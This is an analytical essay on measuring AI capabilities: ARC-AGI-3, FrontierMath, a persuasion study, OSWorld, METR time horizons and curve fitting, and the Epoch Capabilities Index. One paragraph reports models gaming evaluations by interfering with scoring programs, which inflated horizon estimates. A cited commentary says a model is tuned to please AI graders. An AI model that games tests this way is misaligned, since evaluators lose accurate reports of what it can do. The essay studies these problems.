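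ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.37%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, which Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called both scandalously good and scandalously bad. He added that if the trend simply continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

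The difference between Astra's two scores comes largely from memory. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other, it keeps its earlier reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long sessions. OpenAI had argued for such a change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), saying that agents do best when they remember what they have done. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models with each other, but the 99.9% score seems more relevant for a comparison with people, who also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

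ARC-AGI-3 also has a ceiling near human level built into its scoring. The score for each level of a game is

score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

The human baseline comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs 100 actions where that person needs 10 scores 1%, and a system that needs only 5 scores 100%, the same as one that needs 10. Scores would level off at human level even if models kept improving, so detecting superhuman play requires counting actions. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten, but this result leaves little doubt that average human performance is no longer the limit.

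These gains may be narrower than they look. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder notes that Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It did worse than the older model on one game that combined familiar rules in an unfamiliar way.

### Problems that nobody had solved

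Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set. The model then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

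A test with an answer key can't show that AI has surpassed every human, because someone had to know the answers. It can show that one system matches many specialists in their own fields, which no single mathematician is likely to do. Correct solutions to open problems are better evidence on whether AI can surpass the best humans.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks of points and lines. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its November models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It says they also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, translating it into a language in which a computer can check every step. That would be impressively fast, but people had already proved the theorem.

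The largest set of claims came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. They include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them. Even then, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the text. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Support for the claims will remain very uneven until outside mathematicians have worked through the rest. But if AI can't surpass the best humans, all of the results must be wrong, trivial or within easy reach of a person who tried, which seems unlikely.

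### Persuasion against champions

Persuasion is a useful contrast because it has no answer key, yet researchers can measure its effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, totalling 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

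The AI systems moved opinion about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how far each group of people moved opinion on the same measure, and the AI's lead over each group.

| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
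| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Board-game players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave the returning debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Their improvement of one point was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the study's 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's.

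The AI won by volume, writing 294 words per message almost instantly while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Someone who believes in a human ceiling could fairly say that the AI's arguments were no better than a champion's at the same length and speed. But speed is part of performance, and without those limits the AI changed people's minds more.

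In another experiment, 18 professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen to 0.4, too small to detect. All the conversations were between strangers and in text, so the study doesn't show that AI would be more persuasive than a politician or a friend talking face to face.

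### Where people are still ahead

AI systems do much worse when a job is long and every part has to be right. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether they can carry out complete professional workflows on a computer, such as filing an expense claim across several applications. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and Epoch AI explains that a task counts as fully completed only if it passes all of them. On Steel.dev's July 2026 leaderboard, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 54.8% of the checkpoints but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

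The completion rate is low largely because a system must pass every checkpoint to complete a task. If checkpoints were independent, a system with a 94.4% chance of passing each one would complete about 21% of tasks, and it would need a 99.6% chance to complete 90%. In practice failures cluster, with some workflows going nearly perfectly and others going wrong early. Otherwise, a system that passed 54.8% of checkpoints would complete almost no tasks. Snorkel AI found that agents lose track of changes they can't see on the screen, repeat earlier work and act on outdated plans. The top agents completed almost none of the longest workflows, however many steps they were allowed.

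Scores have risen since. Steel.dev later listed a best full-completion rate of 32.0%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a newer version. The gap has nearly closed if that figure counts only fully completed tasks, but full completion could still be far lower if it includes partial credit. People would also miss some of 27 checkpoints, so the human standard is probably well below 100%.

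Other hard tests have the same problem. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) presented a benchmark of specialist work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scored 12%. A low score shows that a test is hard for AI, but showing that AI is below human level also requires the score of a stated group of specialists.

AI is improving quickly at physical work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in November on RoboDojo, a simulation of a two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released in September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. If that rate is per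 part and a part arrives every ten seconds, the robot makes a mistake about every four minutes, which an employer probably wouldn't accept from a human sorter. Sorting parts is also a small fraction of what people do with their hands.

These gaps would be evidence of a ceiling only if they stopped closing. The full completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 and scores on RoboDojo were both still rising at the latest count.

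### Tasks that nobody can check

By 2017, AI had already surpassed the best humans at board games, and the persuasion experiments show that it can do so outside games too. Progress may still stall on tasks where training has to rely on people's opinions because neither an automated check nor later events can show whether a result is good.

Research judgement is the most important example of a skill that is hard to check. There is no standard answer for which problem is worth three years of a laboratory's time, and the result arrives late and depends partly on luck. The same difficulty appears on a smaller scale in everyday use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, and says it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This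 is one commentator's impression of one model, but it is what we would expect if training improved checkable skills faster than others.

Forecasting contests lie in between. Events eventually show who was right, even if no judge could have known in advance. Some people, called superforecasters, consistently do better than their peers, so there is a skill to learn. A model can practise on questions that resolve within a week, but forecasts about the next decade can't be scored until it is over.

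People can often recognise better work than they can produce, so training on human judgments can take a system above its graders' level, until they can no longer tell good work from better. Sometimes graders reach that limit early. In the persuasion study, people who heard many false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied, and they felt as well informed by false claims as by true ones. Training a system on those ratings would do little to make it more accurate.

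The height of this ceiling depends on how much skill carries over from tasks that a machine can check. An AI that learns careful reasoning from proofs may also write better research plans, but nobody knows how much better. This will be hard to measure, because even the best judges might mistake a plan that is better than they can appreciate for an ordinary or flawed one.

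## Fitting a curve to the length of tasks AI can complete

Most benchmarks are too hard for old models or too easy for new ones, so their scores cover only a few years of progress. METR's time horizon puts models from 2019 to 2026 on one scale, which is why people who expect acceleration and people who doubt it argue over the same chart. But the chart's doubling time is calculated from a series of estimates, each of which depends on the one before. The horizons of the newest models most affect the curve's shape, and they are the least certain.

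### From test runs to a doubling time

METR's method has six steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. Kwa and colleagues started with 170. Of these, 66 take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 range from one minute to about 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. A program scores every task.
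2. Time skilled people on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would.
3. Run the model on each task several times, with software that lets it use tools. METR now makes six runs per task. The original study made about eight, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
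4. Fit a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. Groups of similar tasks get less weight, so that twenty crossword puzzles don't count as twenty independent tests.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. This is the time horizon.
6. Plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

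The curve in step 4 has a simple form. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs, then

odds of success = (h/t)^b

The exponent b describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, so b is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

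Some newer models have flatter curves. METR's first time horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, which puts b near 0.59. A flatter curve makes the horizon more sensitive to small errors in the success rate. If the true success rate at the estimated 50% horizon is 55%, the true horizon is 26% longer than the estimate when b is 0.86 and 41% longer when b is 0.59.

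A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chance on each task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

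The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an AI system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of success halves with each additional stretch of length h:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

The table compares this with METR's curve for a model with a one-hour horizon.

| Human time | METR's curve, b = 0.86 | Constant failure rate |
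|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

In Ord's model, the horizon doubles whenever the failure rate per minute halves. A steady fall in the failure rate produces steady growth in the horizon, which becomes infinite only if mistakes stop altogether. High reliability is also much harder to achieve in this model, because the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. An AI with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of 52 seconds or less.

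The failure rate doesn't seem to be constant in METR's data, though. If GPT-5 failed because of random slips, it would have a roughly even chance on each task near its horizon, but it could do some of those tasks every time and others never. Opus 4.5 also did better on tasks of 4 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, many of which were cybersecurity problems, so length is only part of what makes a task hard. Systems can also recover from mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues name better recovery as one of the main reasons for longer horizons. Ord's formula therefore probably underestimates how often a system that notices its errors will succeed at long tasks.

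### The series so far

The first six horizons below are rounded values from METR's chart, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last is METR's own lower bound.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
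| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The uncertainty has grown along with the horizons. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Lee reports that METR's David Rein stressed that the Opus 4.6 estimate is "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

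METR published a new set of tests in November 2026. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a work week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded, but they fit the earlier trend. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months.

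All these horizons are for self-contained tasks that a computer can score. Horizons on companies' own research are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours.

### How far off a single horizon can be

METR can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if its suite has enough tasks that the model fails. Most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less, and the hardest in the next version took about 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the suite did little to constrain the upper end of its estimated range. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

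Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and timing three people on each of ten such tasks would cost at least $240,000. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take part. METR has therefore had to rely on estimates. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. She doesn't take the figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally.

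Errors in the fitting procedure can also distort the horizon. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. Such a penalty can make the curve too flat. If a model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the horizon. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

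Cheating had a much larger effect. Some models find ways to get a good score without doing the task, for example by interfering with the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of treating them gave 71 hours. Neither counting them as failures nor counting them as successes is obviously right, since a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. METR did not consider the figures robust.

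The human times also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating each task's human time as uncertain. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

Because these errors are ratios, they are easiest to compare as months of progress. The table assumes a doubling time of four months.

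| Source of error | Effect on the horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's correction of March 2026 | up to 20% lower | up to 1.3 months |
| Allowing for people's failed attempts | 28% to 47% higher | 1.4 to 2.2 months |
| Systematic error in the human times | 2.3 times higher or lower | 4.8 months either way |
| One task more or less, Opus 4.6 | 8 or 20 hours | 5.3 months |
| 95% interval, Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 15 months |
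| Treatment of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 to over 270 hours | over 18 months |

Some of these errors affect all models about equally, so they move the line up or down without changing its slope. This is why ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. Later models' horizons would then be too low, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

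In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin rejects the chart more completely. He argues that the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of people small and biased, so the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. For example, the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an employee's work, but they are weaker objections to the trend. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources and changing conditions. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. But even these tasks had automatic scoring, so this evidence doesn't cover work that only a person can judge.

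### Why the doubling time depends on the start date

METR's doubling times for the same chart differ widely depending on the period measured. In its January 2026 release, the horizon doubled every 196 days over the full series since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 (7-fold) and every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold). Later, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and Anthropic wrote of doubling "roughly every four months".

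The rough calculation in the next table shows where the differences come from. Each row gives the average doubling time, in months, from the model in the first column to Opus 4.6. The last two columns use the ends of Opus 4.6's confidence interval instead.

| Starting point | Opus 4.6 at 12 hours | At 5.3 hours | At 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
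| o1, 2024 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5, 2025 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

The doubling time falls as the starting point gets later, as it would if progress were accelerating, but the uncertainty also grows. Since GPT-5, the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.3 months, a range that includes both a dramatic acceleration and a slight slowdown. METR's regression is steadier than these two-model estimates because it uses many models, but a short window still gives the newest and noisiest time-horizon estimates more influence.

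The line fitted to the full series averages the slower growth before 2024 with the faster growth since. If the pace really changed, the 196-day doubling time describes neither period well.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach a work month of 167 hours in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, in June 2027 if every 131 days, and in February 2028 if every 196 days. Kwa and colleagues had projected that it would reach this length between late 2028 and early 2031.

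Picking a start date after seeing the chart can make a change of pace look more certain than it is. The best safeguard is a reason for the date that doesn't come from the chart. There is a fairly good reason to pick 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and developers began to put much more computing power into reinforcement learning. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put the new pace at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of the computing budget that it could no longer grow faster than the budget itself. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November gives no sign of a slowdown yet.

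METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, and found exponential growth there too. This makes it less likely that the growth comes from a peculiarity of METR's own task suite. The horizons differed greatly between areas, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

### Fitting an accelerating curve

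The best-known accelerating fit comes from AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. One version of its forecast assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, then

months for n doublings = 4 × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1

On the accelerating curve, five doublings take 16 months, ten take 26 and twenty take 35, and 40 months is enough for infinitely many. At a steady four months per doubling, ten doublings would take 40 months. The accelerating curve follows the first section's equation with an exponent p of about 1.15.

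The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If each takes only 5% less, ten doublings take 32 months instead of 26, but the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months instead of 40. Ten doublings are more than METR's chart has recorded since GPT-4, so even a long series with little noise would leave the date very uncertain.

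In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objects, among other things, that the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today. The accelerating curve reaches a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in 27 months if it starts from one hour and in 36 months if it starts from one second. Starting from a horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore adds only nine months, compared with 47 on the steady curve. This follows from the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, since the early doublings take up most of the time and all the later ones fit into the little that remains. The forecast therefore depends more on that assumption than on the measured horizon.

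Titotal also objected that the curve fits past models poorly. Extending it backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, makes each earlier doubling longer and places GPT-2, which had a two-second horizon, about 85 months earlier. The true gap was 72 months, which is closer to the 76 given by a steady seven-month doubling time. METR likewise found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But those data end just as the suspected acceleration was beginning, so the test can't rule out acceleration since then.

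The accelerating curve rises from a one-hour horizon in February 2025 to a 40-hour week after 17 months, and the steady four-month curve gets there after 21. GPT-6 Astra, with a horizon of about a work week, came out after 18 months. This is slightly closer to the accelerating curve, but a steady doubling time of 3.4 months fits just as well, and "about a work week" is too vague to show which is right. The next releases should be more informative, because the three doublings after 40 hours take about six months on the accelerating curve and nearly eleven with a steady doubling time of 3.6 months.

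Single model releases have misled people about this trend before. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform*, a thread by tdo (2025), one reader took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against AI 2027's accelerating curve, which put the horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026. The curve was therefore too fast, but by much less than GPT-5's result had suggested.

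The theoretical argument for acceleration is better than the fit. It starts from the definition, which makes the horizon infinite once AI matches skilled people at every length. Kokotajlo has described how this could happen with two quantities: how well a system does at the start of a task, and how much it gains from extra time. AI systems typically start well ahead of people but gain less from each doubling of the time available. People catch up at the length where

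doublings of time until people catch up = AI's initial lead / people's advantage in gain per doubling

Suppose AI leads by 3 points. If people gain one point more than AI from each doubling of the time, they catch up after three doublings, when the time has grown 8-fold. If they gain half a point more, they need six doublings, or 64-fold growth. At a quarter of a point they need twelve, or about 4,000-fold growth, and with no advantage they never catch up. A finite improvement in how well AI uses time is therefore enough to make its horizon infinite.

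If AI improves mainly through a larger initial lead, the same formula gives steady exponential growth. If people's advantage keeps halving but never disappears, the horizon accelerates without becoming infinite. The argument makes acceleration likely if AI reaches human level at all task lengths, but it doesn't show whether or when AI will do so, and it doesn't support 10% over any other figure.

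### Fitting a levelling-off curve

A levelling-off curve is just as hard to rule out. Under the logistic equation in the first section, a quantity at 10% of its ceiling K still grows at 90% of its initial relative rate. Suppose the time horizon has a ceiling of 160 hours, about a month of work, and doubled every four months at first. The doubling from 8 to 16 hours would take 4.3 months. Nobody could detect those extra ten days or so when the horizon estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more. The next three doublings would take 4.7, 5.7 and 10.3 months, so the slowdown would become obvious only as the horizon neared its ceiling.

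The gap between the two curves also stays small for a long time. If E is where the exponential would be, the logistic is at

C = E/(1 + E/K)

When the logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, it is a factor of two below the exponential, a smaller gap than the one between the estimate for Opus 4.6 and either end of its confidence interval. At 80% of the ceiling, the gap is a factor of five, which is easy to detect.

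The same problem appears when people try to estimate the ceiling, K. Suppose a series of models has a horizon of one hour, then four hours eight months later, and is measured a third time after another eight months. If K may also be infinite or negative, exactly one logistic-type curve passes through all three points, and its shape depends on the third measurement.

| Third measurement | What the fitted curve does next |
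|---|---|
| 14 hours | levels off at 64 hours |
| 15 hours | levels off at 136 hours |
| 15.5 hours | levels off at 280 hours |
| 16 hours | keeps doubling every four months |
| 18 hours | becomes infinite ten months later |

Changing one measurement by four hours can move the forecast anywhere from a ceiling at about a week and a half of work to an infinite horizon within the year. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 61 hours wide. A real series has more points, which helps, but most of the information about the bend still comes from the last few. METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic curve, and adds that it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

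Constance Crozier's *Forecasting s-curves is hard* (2020) fitted logistic curves to noisy simulated data and showed that the estimated ceilings varied widely until the data had passed the curve's midpoint.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) and found that the curve's midpoint had already passed. They did this mainly to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and it shows that well, but it looks less convincing as a forecast. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, so if task length had passed that point when the best horizon was about five hours, it could never exceed about ten hours. The estimates since then are 12 hours, at least 16 hours and about 40 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 still included values below ten hours, but it would be surprising if all three estimates were too high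 by so much.

The horizon may also keep rising on tasks that a computer can score while other abilities stall. Newsroom America reports that METR's November tests included two kinds of work that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR would have to repeat these tests on several generations of models to find out whether these abilities have levelled off or are merely lower.

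## Testing for a change of pace in combined benchmark scores

Unlike METR's time horizon, an index that combines many benchmarks doesn't depend on a single suite of tasks. It can add harder tests as the old ones saturate, so it is better suited to detecting a change of pace. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best models' rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed fairly steady for two years. Scores from November 2026 may mark the start of another acceleration, but it is too early to tell.

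### How the index joins different tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they predict the model's score:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty better, but it saturates sooner.

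We can work out the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties from overlapping results. Suppose three benchmarks all have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 88% on benchmark X and 50% on Y, so Y is 20 points harder than X. Model B scores 88% on Y and 50% on Z, so Z is 20 points harder than Y. Model C has taken only Z and scores 88%, so its ability is 40 points above A's, even though the two models have no test in common. On X, Model C would score 99.8%, so its score there would not distinguish it from an even better model.

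Real scores never fit together this neatly, so a computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* later reported 41 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the best scores to rise in a straight line over time.

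### What a point means

If the odds on a benchmark are the score divided by its shortfall from 100%, each additional ECI point multiplies those odds by e^α, where α varies by benchmark. At 14 points a year, the odds triple every year on WeirdML and grow 19-fold on ARC-AGI. Linear growth in the index therefore means exponential growth in the odds on every benchmark.

Task length also grows exponentially, doubling with roughly every five points of ability. Ho and colleagues tested this link by fitting a line between ability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had measured, then checking it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. The 85% is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because any two measures that rise over time will be correlated. The fitted line implies that task length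 doubles about every 4.5 points, close to the rule of thumb of five.

### Looking for a break

A basic test for a change of pace has five steps:

1. List the models that had the highest score when they came out.
2. Fit one straight line to their scores.
3. Fit two lines that meet at a break, try every possible date for the break, and keep the date with the smallest errors.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.
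5. Run the same test on invented data with no break, and count how often it finds one anyway.

The last step matters because two lines always fit at least as well as one. When Ho and colleagues tried the test on simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the pace never changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If the test catches 90% of real accelerations and someone initially thinks an acceleration is 50% likely, a positive result should raise their estimate to only about 70%.

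On the real data, the test placed the break in April 2024, with a later slope 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the twofold increase that Ho and colleagues had required for a detection. Epoch AI later estimated a 90% acceleration, also beginning in April 2024, using data going back to December 2021. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 points a year after it.

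The earlier rate is less certain than the later one. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, the best score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Most of the 8 points a year must therefore come from progress before GPT-4, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. The pace rose 2.5-fold if the true earlier rate was 6 points a year, but only 1.5-fold if it was 10.

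### A better test, and what it can't settle

A flexible curve can easily fit past data, so a fairer test is how well each curve predicts data it hasn't seen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves this way, from a straight line to a hyperbola. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more model and repeated both steps. They used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML.

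On the first three, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and one for all the others. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, possibly because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change.

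This is good evidence that progress sped up in programming and mathematics. The three measures that agree are less independent than they look, because all of them are weighted towards tasks whose answers a computer can check. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the test can't distinguish a single switch to a faster pace from continuing acceleration.

Reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration either. The break in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and ordinary models also seem to have started improving faster. On Epoch AI's scores, the best ordinary model gained about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then about 11 a year from there to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The first rate is very rough because GPT-4's score is uncertain.

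### How the window changes the rate

Epoch AI gives the rate since September 2024 as 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Choosing other start and end points changes the estimated rate a lot. The 167 in the table is Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the 174 comes from Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data.

| From | To | Scores | Points per year |
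|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 130.0 to 150.0 | 17.7 |
| o1, December 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 142.7 to 150.0 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 150.0 to 167 | 15.8 |
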